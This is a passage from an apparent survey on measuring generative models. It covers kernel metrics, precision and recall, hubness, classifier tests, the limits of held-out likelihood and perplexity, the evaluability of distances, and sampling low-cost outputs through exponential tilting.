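The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) replaces the two Gaussians with an MMD on the same features. It does not have this bias, but it can miss large differences. In *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) took two samples of real data, altered one in a known way and tested whether standard kernels could detect the change. With 780 items in each sample, KID's default kernel and a default Gaussian kernel detected a small shift of the mean in every run. They also tested a rotation that changed which features vary together but kept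 the mean and total spread the same. The rotation was at least as large as the shift in Wasserstein distance, yet each kernel detected it in at most 4 of 20 runs. The Gaussian kernel detected the rotation in every run with 10,000 images, but KID's kernel still missed it in three of five runs with 20,000. A KID near zero may therefore mean only that the averages agree. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski recommend reporting the sample size and which kinds of change the chosen kernel can detect at that size.

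### Precision, recall and misleading neighbours

A single distance doesn't distinguish a model that produces bad pictures from one that leaves out whole kinds of picture. Precision and recall measure these failures separately. Precision uses a ball around each real example in feature space, reaching to its k-th nearest real neighbour. It is the share of generated examples that lie inside at least one ball, so it penalises examples unlike the real ones. Recall is the share of real examples that lie inside at least one ball constructed the same way around generated examples, so it penalises missing modes.

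The balls are often much too big. An outlier, for example, has distant neighbours and so gets a very large ball. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, also found that precision and recall do not show a match when two distributions are identical. They proposed density, which counts how many real balls contain each generated example, and coverage, the share of real balls that contain a generated example. But Vashist and colleagues found that their two pentagons get perfect precision, recall, coverage and Fréchet distance. When they added visible distortion to 5,000 photographs and compared them with the originals, precision stayed at 1.00.

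Copying can make these scores more misleading than FID. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020), in *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*, describe a model that outputs only the two training examples that are farthest apart. Measured against the training set with k = 1, its precision is perfect because both pictures are real. Its recall is also perfect because the ball around each picture reaches the other, and no training example is farther away than that.

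Vashist and colleagues replace the balls with two average distances, one from each generated example to its nearest real one and the other from each real example to its nearest generated one. These averages did respond to the distorted photographs. But the first average would be zero for a model that copied its reference pictures, so this score also needs a separate check for copying.

All these scores assume that a near neighbour in feature space is a similar picture, and in many dimensions that assumption often fails. Some points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while many points are among the nearest neighbours of none. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) explains this with a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. Nearly all its points lie about √d from the centre, and any two of them are almost at right angles, so they are about √(2d) apart. A point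 slightly closer to the centre than the rest is therefore slightly closer to all of them, which makes it a hub. A generated point at the centre is in a region without data, but when d is large enough it is closer to the real points than they are to one another, so it falls inside the balls around them and counts as realistic.

Hubs arise wherever the density of the data varies, so more data does not remove them. High dimension alone does not cause them, since points spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs. The correction by Salvy and colleagues stretches distances around points in crowded regions and shrinks them in sparse ones until every real point has the same average distance to its neighbours. It then gives each generated point a scaling factor based only on its real neighbours, and rejects the point if that factor differs too much from theirs.

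One test compared an existing coverage score with a corrected version on an image generator, with and without guidance. Guidance makes pictures fit their label better but reduces their variety, so a coverage score should fall when guidance is on. The existing score rose from 0.64 to 0.83, whereas the corrected score fell from 0.79 to 0.55.

Hubs explain only some of the failures. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran six pairs of such scores through simple artificial tests with known answers, and every score failed many of them. On their 30 criteria, correcting for hubs raised the best realism score from 18 passes to 23 and the best coverage score from 18 to 22. No score could reliably detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions matched. They conclude that no score of this kind can establish whether a model is good in absolute terms, as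 opposed to better than another.

### Classifiers that try to tell real from generated

One can also train a classifier to tell real examples from generated ones and measure its accuracy on new examples. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, proposed this for models such as generative adversarial networks that give no probabilities. With equal numbers of real and generated examples, the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½ TV, where TV is the total variation distance. An ideal classifier would be right 50.5% of the time against model A and 55% against model B.

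A real classifier may fall well short of the ideal, which makes the model look better than it is. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to data from a mixture of several Gaussians. They knew the formulas for both distributions, so they could calculate the best possible accuracy, which was 65%. A neural network with too few training examples or too few hidden units scored about 50%, the accuracy expected if the two distributions were the same. Researchers can therefore get a flattering result by putting little effort into the classifier. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) proposes a way to build strong tests from weak classifiers.

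A strong classifier has the opposite problem. Suppose a model gets every feature wrong by a quarter of a standard deviation, and the features are independent and Gaussian. The best possible accuracy in telling its samples from real ones is 55% with one feature and 89% with a hundred. In many dimensions, accuracy is close to 100% for most models, so it can't be used to rank them. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian and a mixture of twenty Gaussians to images of the handwritten digit 1. The mixture's digits looked better, but a classifier distinguished both models' samples from real images with 100% accuracy.

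### Known and hypothetical truths

When the true distribution has a known formula, as it did for Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres, and the model gives a probability for each outcome, researchers can compute the KL divergence itself instead of these substitutes. Gili and colleagues weighted their training portfolios by a softmax of financial risk. Applying a formula like this to every valid portfolio would define a distribution with known probabilities. If a portfolio holds 10 assets out of 20, there are 184,756 valid portfolios, few enough for a computer to add up every term in the KL divergence.

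Simulators like the one used for Pan and Kern's maps are an intermediate case, because they provide new samples but no formula for the probability of a map.

We assume that a dataset of photographs is a sample from some true distribution. Nobody has specified that distribution, so we can't compute the exact value of a score. When Chen and colleagues tested their FID estimators on ImageNet models, they had to compare the results with estimates from 300,000 generated images, and even at that size the usual formula was sometimes noticeably too high. Scores also depend on the choice of dataset. Lee and Kim found that extra denoising steps moved Stable Diffusion further from COCO but closer to some other image collections.

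Researchers can measure closeness to the true distribution in many ways, and *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) reviews more than 24 of them. Naming the measure does not always specify the calculation. *A Standardized Framework for Evaluating Gene Expression Generative Models* (Rubbi, Di Francesco and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods for generating gene-expression data and found no two with the same evaluation procedure. Some papers used "Wasserstein distance" to mean an average over single genes, and others used it to mean a distance between whole cells, computed in anything from 30 to 100 dimensions. A claim that a model generalises, in the sense of distribution inference, has a definite meaning only if researchers report the measure, the space in which they computed it and the number of samples they used.

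## Why are held-out likelihood and cross-entropy inadequate in high dimensions?

Researchers who can't compute a distance to the true distribution often use held-out likelihood, the average log-probability a model assigns to examples kept out of training. It needs no feature space or kernel, and it is the standard measure for language models. The negative of this average estimates the cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by an unknown constant.

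### What a held-out average estimates

For a true distribution P and a model Q, the cross-entropy H(P, Q) is the average of −ln Q(x) over draws from P. Since ln Q(x) = ln P(x) − ln(P(x)/Q(x)), it splits into two parts:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x) + Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

H(P) is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable they are even to someone who knows the true distribution. It is the same for every model.

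The score −(1/m) Σ ln Q(x_i) on m held-out examples estimates the cross-entropy, because it is an average over draws from P. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) points out that the cross-entropy in base 2 is the average number of bits per example that a lossless compression scheme built around the model would need. The entropy is the lowest average any scheme could reach, and the KL divergence is the average number of extra bits used beyond that minimum. Language-model researchers usually report perplexity, the exponential of the score, most often computed per token (a word or word fragment). Perplexity ranks models in the same order as the score.

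In the earlier case of four outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.19 and 0.01, the entropy is 1.069 nats. Model B, which learned 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, has a cross-entropy of 1.148. Someone with only samples would see a score near 1.148 and couldn't tell whether it came from a good model of unpredictable data or a poor model of predictable data. If another model scored 1.100, they could conclude that this model was about 0.048 nats closer to the truth, but not that either model was close.

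One way to estimate the entropy is by extrapolation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fits the common formula L = ε + a/p^α + b/d^β, where L is the loss (the cross-entropy), p the number of parameters and d the amount of training data. The constant ε is the loss that would remain however large p and d became. If the formula is right, ε is at least as large as the entropy, but it may be larger because it includes any error that this family of models never eliminates. The fit is also delicate, since Lourie and colleagues got no usable law with 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size and needed 256 for an accurate one.

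Held-out likelihood can also mislead for images, because computers store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255 while many models assign a density to continuous values. Such a model can put a narrow, tall spike on every whole number and reach an arbitrarily high likelihood, even on held-out images, without having learned anything about images. The usual remedy is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every value. Theis and colleagues show that the average log-density of the noisy images then can't exceed the average log-probability that a corresponding discrete model gives the original ones, so the spikes no longer help.

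### A model that outputs static

Even an exact value of the cross-entropy would reveal little about a model's outputs. Let p be an excellent image model and q a source of random static. The mixture 0.01p + 0.99q draws from p once in a hundred times and otherwise produces static. For any picture x, the mixture's probability is at least 0.01p(x), so

ln[0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x)] ≥ ln p(x) − ln 100.

The mixture loses at most ln 100, about 4.61 nats, per picture. Theis and colleagues, who credit the argument to van den Oord and Dambre, point out that on CIFAR-10 the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats per picture. Each CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, so the mixture loses at most about 0.0015 nats per number.

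The log-probability of a picture grows in proportion to its size, but the penalty for the static stays the same. This is arithmetic, so it applies to today's models as much as to those of 2015. Even if only one output in a million were a real picture, the penalty would be at most 13.8 nats. Total variation distance, by contrast, is sensitive to the static. If p matches the true distribution and the static never resembles a real picture, the mixture with 99% static is at a distance of 0.99 from the true distribution, out of a maximum of 1.

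On a large held-out set, p would still rank above the mixture, because it scores 4.61 nats better. But likelihood can also rank the mixture above a model with much better samples. If a rival model always produced decent pictures but assigned real pictures a log-likelihood 100 nats lower than p does, the mixture would beat it by about 95 nats, although 99% of the mixture's output is static.

The mixture loses little log-likelihood because it chooses between sense and nonsense only once per picture. If a language model made the same choice at every token, it could lose up to 4.61 nats per token, and the total loss would grow with the length of the text.

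Theis and colleagues don't conclude that likelihood is a bad measure. The mixture would still be very good at compressing pictures or filling in their missing parts, even though it is useless for generating them. After it sees some real pixels x, the weight it gives to p is σ(ln p(x) − ln q(x) − ln 99), where σ is the logistic function. If the log-likelihood of those pixels is hundreds of nats higher under p than under the static, this weight is practically 1.

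Such a mixture is artificial, but a related fault arises when a model is too simple for its data. Theis and colleagues fitted a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of several Gaussians. Minimising the KL divergence made it wide enough to cover all the data, so it also put a lot of probability where there was no data. Minimising the maximum mean discrepancy gave a narrower Gaussian that fitted one cluster well and put little probability on the rest.

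### Good samples with a terrible likelihood

It is just as easy to construct the opposite failure, a model with perfect-looking samples and a very low held-out likelihood. Suppose a program stores the training pictures, picks one at random and adds noise too faint to see. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a new picture typically differs from the nearest stored one by 0.1 in each value, then the new picture's log-density contains a term of −0.1²/(2 × 0.01²) = −50 for each of the 3,072 values. These terms sum to about −154,000.

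We can also replace the static with this copying program. The mixture then produces copies 99% of the time, so its outputs look real, and its held-out likelihood is still within 4.61 nats of p's. A good held-out score therefore doesn't rule out a model that mostly copies. Comparing that score with the training score would reveal the copying here, because the copying program makes the training pictures far more probable than fresh ones. Measures based only on samples can fail to show even that gap, as Marion and Wu found with distances between collections of images.

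Researchers used to evaluate models that provide no likelihood with a Parzen-window estimate. They generated many samples, centred a small Gaussian on each and computed the likelihood of held-out data under the resulting mixture. Theis and colleagues tested this method on image patches of only 6 by 6 pixels, using a Gaussian model whose true likelihood they could calculate. The estimate remained far too low, and they judged that getting close to the true value would take an infeasible number of samples.

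Parzen-window estimates don't rank models reliably either. On handwritten digits, real training images, which are samples from the true distribution, scored 243 nats. Theis and colleagues then built a crude model that draws at random from 10,000 averages of similar training digits, found by k-means clustering. It scored 313, more than any other model in their comparison, even though its actual log-likelihood is minus infinity. Blurred averages can score higher than real data because in many dimensions an average, like a hub, lies closer to a fresh example than other real examples do.

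### Ranking two models from a finite sample

A held-out average is an estimate of the cross-entropy, and a rare example can dominate the true value. In the four-outcome example above, model A gave the last outcome zero probability, so its cross-entropy is infinite. But a held-out set of 50 examples has a 60% chance of missing that outcome, and when it does, A almost always scores better than B. A thousand examples would almost certainly include it. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, no fixed number of examples is enough.

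An evaluator receives two models and m examples from the true distribution, and has to choose the model that is closer to the truth. The evaluator can compute any probability under either model, so only the truth is unknown. A distance is weakly evaluable with factor c if some method chooses, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose distance from the truth is at most c times the other's plus a small error ε. The required m may depend on c, δ and ε, but not on the models or the truth. If c = 1 is possible, the distance is strongly evaluable. A distance is estimable if the examples suffice to calculate its value to within ε. Every estimable distance is strongly evaluable, because one can estimate both models' distances from the truth and compare them.

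The KL divergence is not evaluable with any factor. The proof uses three outcomes, a small probability η and a large number M. Two models agree on a common outcome and swap the probabilities η and ηe^(−M) between two rare ones. With η = 10⁻⁶ and M = 10⁷ they look like this:

| Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.999999 | 0.999999 |
| First rare outcome | 10⁻⁶ × e^(−10,000,000) | 10⁻⁶ |
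| Second rare outcome | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ × e^(−10,000,000) |

Suppose each model is equally likely to be the true distribution. The correct model has a KL divergence of zero, and the other has a divergence of ηM(1 − e^(−M)), which is about 10 nats. Only a rare outcome can reveal which model is correct. In 100,000 held-out examples, the chance of seeing no such outcome is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90%. In that case both models get exactly the same score and any method can only guess, so its overall chance of choosing the wrong model is at least 45%. With ten million examples the evaluator would almost certainly succeed, but the problem would return with η = 10⁻⁹ and M = 10¹⁰.

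Real comparisons are usually more reliable than this construction suggests. It needs a gap of ten million nats on a single example, which can be ruled out for small pictures by mixing a uniform distribution into the model. A uniform distribution over all 32-by-32 colour pictures gives each one a log-probability of −3,072 × ln 256, or about −17,000. Giving it 1% of the weight lowers the log-probability of any picture by at most about 0.01 nats and ensures that none falls below about −17,040. An event with probability 10⁻⁶ can then add at most 0.017 nats to the KL divergence. The mixing also turns 1% of the outputs into static, but this barely changes the likelihood. It protects less well as examples get longer. For a text of a million tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the lowest possible log-probability is about −10.8 million nats, so one rare kind of document could again decide the comparison.

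Estimating the average of a bounded score can also require many examples. For a function with values between −B and B, Aiyer and colleagues give a sample size proportional to B²/ε², where ε is the error. With B near 17,000 and an error of one nat, this is hundreds of millions of pictures. The scores of real models usually vary much less between pictures than this worst case allows, so estimating their averages takes fewer examples. Even so, the absence of catastrophic examples from a held-out set doesn't rule out that they exist.

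### Distances that a sample can rank

Total variation distance works better because a rare event can't contribute more than its own probability. When the set of possible outputs is huge, estimating this distance takes an impractical number of examples. But an evaluator can still choose between two models and be confident that the chosen model's distance from the true distribution is at most three times that of the better one, up to sampling error.

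The standard method uses the set A of outcomes to which model 1 assigns higher probability than model 2 does. The evaluator measures the share of held-out examples that fall in A and picks the model whose probability for A is closer to that share. If this is model 1 and we ignore sampling error, its probability for A is off by no more than model 2's, which is off by at most model 2's total variation distance from the truth. The two models' probabilities for A therefore differ by at most twice that distance. On A, this difference equals the total variation distance between the models, so by the triangle inequality model 1's distance from the truth is at most three times model 2's.

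The evaluator has to estimate only one frequency, so the required number of examples doesn't grow with the size of the pictures. But the guarantee is loose, because the chosen model might be at a distance of 0.6 when the rejected one was at 0.2. Bousquet and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can guarantee a factor smaller than three.

Perplexity doesn't achieve even this. Aiyer and colleagues prove that choosing the model with the better held-out likelihood can fail for total variation distance with any factor, and more data doesn't help. These numbers follow the pattern of their proof:

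| | Truth | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common outcome | 0.9 | 0.4 | Almost 1 |
| Uncommon outcome | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × e^(−50) |
| Impossible outcome | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total variation distance from the truth | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy (nats) | 0.33 | 1.05 | 5.23 |

Half of model 1's outputs are impossible, yet it has a much better likelihood than model 2, whose only fault is missing the uncommon outcome. The impossible outcome never appears in held-out data, so model 1's likelihood is lowered only by the probability it took away from the common outcome. Aiyer and colleagues define a restricted KL divergence that may leave out the worst examples, up to a fixed share of the data, and show that held-out likelihood can misrank models by that measure too.

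The strongest positive results concern integral probability metrics, which compare two distributions' averages over a class of test functions. A test function might check whether a generated program runs correctly or record the length of an email. For a single yes-or-no test, about 18,400 held-out examples are enough to estimate the true pass rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the data's dimension.

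Whether a metric based on a class of yes-or-no tests is estimable depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the tests can split into passes and fails in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, the metric is estimable, and the number of examples required grows roughly in proportion to it. If it is infinite, as it is for total variation distance on an unlimited set of outcomes, the best possible factor is 3. A metric based on a small class of tests can therefore be estimated reliably, but it does not reflect differences that the tests don't measure.

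In April, Aiyer and colleagues proved only part of this for tests that return a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. They left open whether the best factor could lie between 1 and 3. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) showed in May that it cannot, because every integral probability metric with bounded tests is either estimable or evaluable with factor 3 and no better. For these metrics, an evaluator who can always pick the closer model can therefore also measure how far away it is, which the April paper had also left open.

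Whether the metric can be estimated depends on the fat-shattering dimension, which extends the VC dimension to numerical tests. At scale γ, it is the largest number of examples on which the tests can produce every pattern of high and low values, with a gap of γ between the two. The metric is estimable if this dimension is finite at every scale. If it is infinite at some scale, there are many separate groups of examples for which the metric, applied to mixtures of the groups, behaves almost exactly like a scaled-down total variation distance. The known limit of 3 for total variation then applies to the metric too. Earlier techniques lost a factor of two in this step, which was enough to make the argument fail.

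These results describe what is possible with a finite number of examples, which may be enormous. Aiyer and colleagues point out that if there are only N possible outcomes, every bounded metric of this kind can be estimated from a number of examples proportional to N/ε². N is 16 for four-bit strings, but has more than 7,000 digits for 32-by-32 colour pictures. The Wasserstein distance has a milder form of the same problem. It can be estimated for pictures with values between 0 and 1, but the fat-shattering dimension at small scales grows exponentially with the number of values per picture. How quickly the necessary sample grows as the factor falls from 3 to 1 is still an open question.

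### When likelihood ranks correctly

Defenders of held-out likelihood can reply that these failures occur only with strange models. Aiyer and colleagues prove a version of this reply. Suppose one of the two candidate models gives every outcome a probability between 1 − Δ and 1 + Δ times the true one, where Δ is at most of order ε². Then on the order of 1/ε² examples are enough for the model with the higher likelihood to be within ε of the true distribution in total variation distance.

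The proof first shows that the good candidate's held-out score must be close to that of the true distribution, because its probabilities are so close to the true ones. It then shows that any model more than ε from the true distribution is very unlikely to score that well, with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. So if the other model scores better than the good candidate, it is very likely close to the truth too. Only one of the candidates has to meet the condition, and the evaluator doesn't need to know which.

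Closeness in ratio is still a demanding condition in high dimensions, because the probability of a text is a product with one factor per token. If a model overestimates each factor by only 0.1%, it overestimates the probability of a 1,000-token text by a factor of 2.7. Staying within 1% for the whole text would require errors of about 0.001% per token, if they all went in the same direction. Held-out data can't confirm that a model meets the condition, for the same reason that they can't rule out a rare catastrophe. Aiyer and colleagues see the theorem as support for using perplexity in practice, but warn against using it without understanding the models being compared.

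### Does a lower loss predict better performance?

Developers of language models care about the loss mainly because they expect a model with a lower loss to be more capable, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) re-examined data and models from existing studies and found that better perplexity does not always bring better results on downstream tasks. It put the share of tasks that improve predictably at as little as 39%. On other tasks, performance sometimes jumped suddenly or got worse before it got better. Changing the training text, the validation text or the task could change the relationship between perplexity and performance.

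They nevertheless rely on the loss in their own work, citing a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they reach the same loss, even when they differ in size, architecture, training settings or tokenizer. This is consistent with the 39%, because two models with equal losses can have equal abilities even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be at a lower loss. The result also implies that comparing losses is much more informative when the models were trained on the same data.

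*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark accuracy directly from the amount of computation used in training, rather than from the loss, and reports that this works on several popular benchmarks. The problem also extends beyond ordinary text. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), models trained on molecules written as strings of characters reached a lower loss with every increase in model or data size, but the loss alone failed to predict the results on some downstream tasks.

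Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer an explanation for some of these failures. They study best-of-N sampling, in which a user draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that scores highest on the task. For this purpose a good answer only has to be common enough to turn up among the N. Their coverage profile measures how often it isn't:

Cov_N = the probability, for x drawn from P, that P(x)/Q(x) ≥ N.

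The coverage profile is the share of real examples that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower is better. The KL divergence is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)), while the coverage profile describes the upper tail of the same quantity. Model A from the four-outcome case has an infinite KL divergence, but its coverage profile is only 0.01 for every N from 2 upwards. The mixture that outputs 99% static makes real pictures at most 100 times too rare, so its profile is zero for any N above 100. Someone who drew 1,000 pictures from this mixture and could recognise the good ones would have about ten to choose from.

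A low KL divergence gives only a weak guarantee of good coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most KL/ln(N/e). With a divergence of 10 nats, N would have to be about 10⁴⁴ to bring this bound down to 10%. For whole texts, the divergence also tends to grow with length, so the bound soon becomes useless. Actual coverage can be much better than the bound. When they trained models on a synthetic graph-reasoning task with a known data distribution, the final KL divergence rose in proportion to the length of the answers, but the coverage profile did not depend on length.

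The argument from maximum likelihood is that each training example a model makes N times too rare lowers its log-likelihood by about ln N compared with the true distribution, so a model with many such examples can't be the best fit. This holds only if the model can represent the true distribution. The data must also contain good answers, because a model can cover the data perfectly and still never produce an answer the data lack.

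KL divergence and coverage can move in opposite directions during training. On the graph task, the KL divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse, and the loss could be anti-correlated with best-of-N performance. Choosing among saved versions of the model with a tournament based on estimated coverage therefore worked better than keeping the version with the lowest KL divergence.

But ranking models by their exact coverage profile from samples is as hard as ranking them by KL divergence. Aiyer and colleagues prove this with models whose ratios lie right at the threshold. For example, suppose N = 10 and two outcomes have true probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. One model gives the first outcome 0.09, a tenth of its true probability, so its profile is 0.9. Another gives the second outcome 0.01, also a tenth, so its profile is 0.1 and it looks much better. If the first outcome's true probability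 falls by one part in a billion and the second's rises to match, a change no realistic sample could detect, the first model's profile drops to zero and it becomes the better of the two.

Ranking becomes possible if all ratios stay a fixed distance from N and every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. The second condition is unrealistic for text or pictures, because a minimum of one in a million would allow at most a million possible outcomes.

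### A goal that is hard to measure

In the three-outcome construction, one model matches the true distribution exactly and the other is 10 nats away from it, even if no one ever draws the example that distinguishes them. This fits the view of Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres that poor held-out approximations make generalisation hard to measure but do not change what generalisation is.

They also call the true distribution "merely hypothetical" when neither an explicit formula nor an endless supply of examples defines it. In that case, there may be more than one reasonable target for the model to match. Theis and colleagues recommend testing a model directly on its intended application. Someone who wants convincing pictures can judge the pictures, and a model can do well on that test without having inferred the distribution.

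## Why is sampling low-objective solutions a different task?

Suppose a process tosses a fair coin 100 times and writes a one for each head and a zero for each tail. All 2¹⁰⁰ strings are equally likely, so a model that has learned this distribution perfectly also produces 100 independent fair bits. Now let the objective be the number of ones in a string, and suppose someone wants strings with an objective value of 20 or less. The perfect model produces such a string about once in 1.8 billion draws.

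A second model makes each bit a one with probability 0.2. About 56% of its strings have 20 ones or fewer, so it is far better at this task, but it has learned the wrong distribution. KL(true ‖ model) is 22.3 nats for the whole string, since each bit contributes ½ ln(0.5/0.2) + ½ ln(0.5/0.8), or about 0.223 nats. KL(model ‖ true) is 19.3 nats. The total variation distance is above 0.99, because you can nearly always tell which distribution a string came from by counting its ones.

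### The target distribution

Both tasks start from iid samples of a data distribution P. Low-objective sampling adds a cost function c and aims at a different distribution, one that favours low costs. One option is to restrict P to outputs that cost at most some threshold τ:

P_τ(x) = P(x) / P(c ≤ τ) if c(x) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who drew from P and threw away every output above the threshold would get this distribution. The other option is exponential tilting, which keeps every output but reweights it by its cost:

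P_T(x) = P(x) e^(−c(x)/T) / Z, where Z = Σ P(x) e^(−c(x)/T).

The temperature T sets how strongly the tilt favours outputs with low objective values. At a very high temperature, the tilted distribution is almost the same as P. As T falls to zero, the distribution concentrates on the outputs with the lowest objective value in the support of P, a limit that *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes in terms of rewards. Tilting the coin tosses leaves the bits independent, and each bit is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/T)). The second model is therefore the fair distribution tilted at T = 1/ln 4, or about 0.72.

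Neither option can produce an output that has probability zero under P. In the four-bit example, tilting favours 0011 over the other strings with two ones, but 0000 still has probability zero at every temperature. Someone who wants 0000 has to drop P from the definition and minimise the objective over a larger set of strings.

Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres describe the task as sampling from a distribution without having samples from it. How far this is true depends on the threshold. Among 1,000 fair strings, about 184 have 45 ones or fewer. These are iid samples from the distribution restricted to such strings, so fitting a model to them is ordinary distribution inference. With a threshold of 40, about 28 strings are left. With a threshold of 20, the chance of having at least one is about one in 1.8 million.

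Researchers who design proteins usually face the last of these cases. In *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019) fit a generative model to known sequences and use a separate predictor, the "oracle", to estimate a property such as fluorescence. Their target is the generative model conditioned on the property passing a threshold. In principle, they could fit a new model to this target by maximum likelihood, weighting each sample from the original model by its probability of passing. But when the threshold is demanding, nearly all the weights are close to zero, so the new model has almost no data to fit. They note in a footnote that the problem would be easy without a special method if passing were not so rare.

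Brookes and Listgarten had already described this difficulty in *Design by adaptive sampling* (2018). In both papers, the remedy is to start with a threshold that many samples pass and tighten it as the model shifts. This requires applying the oracle to new outputs at every stage, so the information about how to shift the model comes from the oracle, not from the original sequences.

### Why samples alone cannot identify the objective

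The same coin tosses are compatible with the opposite objective, which counts zeros. The lowest-objective string is then 111…1 instead of 000…0, and these two differ in every position. A learner given only the training strings must behave the same way whichever objective is real. No string has both at most 20 ones and at most 20 zeros, so the learner's success rates on the two objectives add up to at most 100%, and at least one of them is at most 50%.

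The limit becomes much tighter when there are more possible objectives. Suppose any string s can be the ideal, and the cost is the number of positions in which an output differs from s. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such objectives, and the training strings carry no information about which one is real. Any given output is within 20 positions of only one in 1.8 billion of the possible ideals, so every learner that sees only the strings succeeds at exactly this rate, averaged over all the objectives. This holds whether the learner copies its examples, infers the distribution perfectly or always outputs 000…0, and more examples don't help. The second model does better on the number of ones only because someone who knew the cost chose the probability 0.2.

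This argument assumes that the process that generated the examples is unrelated to the objective. If someone has selected the examples for low objective values, as Gili and colleagues do by weighting their training portfolios, the examples carry some information about the objective.

### Why costs measured on the samples are not enough either

Suppose each of 1,000 training strings is labelled with its number of ones, the objective to be minimised. The lowest label will typically be about 34. Now suppose a second objective equals the number of ones for strings with at least 30 ones, but is 100 for all other strings. There is a 98% chance that no training string has fewer than 30 ones, in which case both objectives fit the labels perfectly. Yet a string with 10 ones is excellent under the first objective and as bad as possible under the second.

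A common approach is to fit a surrogate, a model that predicts the objective, and search for the design with the best prediction. In *Functional Graphical Models*, Kuba, Uehara and colleagues (2024) analyse the case where the surrogate can be any function. It can then match every measured value and still predict anything for untested designs. If those predictions are random, the search picks a design whose prediction happens to be good, whatever its real value. If they are as pessimistic as possible, the search returns the best design in the training data, which here is the string with 34 ones.

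An assumption about the objective can change this. If we know that each bit contributes separately to the cost, there are only 101 unknown numbers, one for each bit and one constant, and a little over a hundred labelled strings will almost always determine them. The learner can then output 000…0 although it has never seen anything close to it. This works because each bit is zero in about half of the training strings, even though the probability that a given training string is zero everywhere is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The assumption also rules out the rival objective, which is not a sum of separate contributions.

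Kuba and colleagues prove a more general result for objectives that are sums of parts, where each part depends on only some of the variables. The data have to include good settings for each part, but no single example has to combine them. *Design-Bench* (2022), a set of benchmark problems for this kind of optimisation, also attributes improvements beyond the best training design to such compositional structure. Some assumptions are too weak, however. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews objectives that are easy to learn on average and easy to minimise directly, but impossible to minimise well from a realistic number of labelled samples.

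The alternative is to evaluate the objective on new strings. One could then start from any training string, flip its bits one at a time and keep each flip that lowers the objective. If the objective is the number of ones, this search reaches 000…0 after 100 flips. Under the rival objective, it stops at a string with 30 ones, which minimises that objective.

### The least price of a lower cost

Suppose the objective value c of every string is known and the model has learned P perfectly. P and c together determine the target, so no information is missing. We can still ask how far a model must move from P to reach a given average objective value.

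For any model Q, add its average cost to T times its reverse KL divergence from P:

J(Q) = E_Q[c] + T · KL(Q‖P).

The definition of the tilted distribution rearranges to c(x) = T ln(P(x)/P_T(x)) − T ln Z. Substituting this into the average cost gives

J(Q) = T Σ Q(x) ln(P(x)/P_T(x)) + T Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)) − T ln Z
= T · KL(Q‖P_T) − T ln Z.

The last term is the same for every model. The first is zero if Q equals P_T and positive otherwise, so the tilted distribution is the only minimiser. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves this for rewards instead of costs, and shows that any other model falls short of the optimum by exactly T times its reverse KL divergence from the tilted distribution.

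It follows that no model with the same average cost as P_T, or a lower one, can have a smaller reverse KL divergence from P, since its J would then be below the minimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows exactly how much more the others pay. If Q has the same average cost as P_T, then

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P_T) + KL(P_T‖P).

For example, a model that outputs 000…0 with probability 0.6 and fair coin tosses otherwise has an average objective value of 20, like the second model. But its reverse KL divergence is 40.9 nats, compared with 19.3 for the second model.

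For the coin tosses, the trade-off looks like this:

| Probability of a one | Average cost | Temperature | Reverse KL (nats) | Strings with 20 ones or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | Infinite | 0 | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| 0.4 | 40 | 2.47 | 2.0 | 1 in 61,000 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 1.18 | 8.2 | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.72 | 19.3 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.46 | 36.8 | 99.9% |
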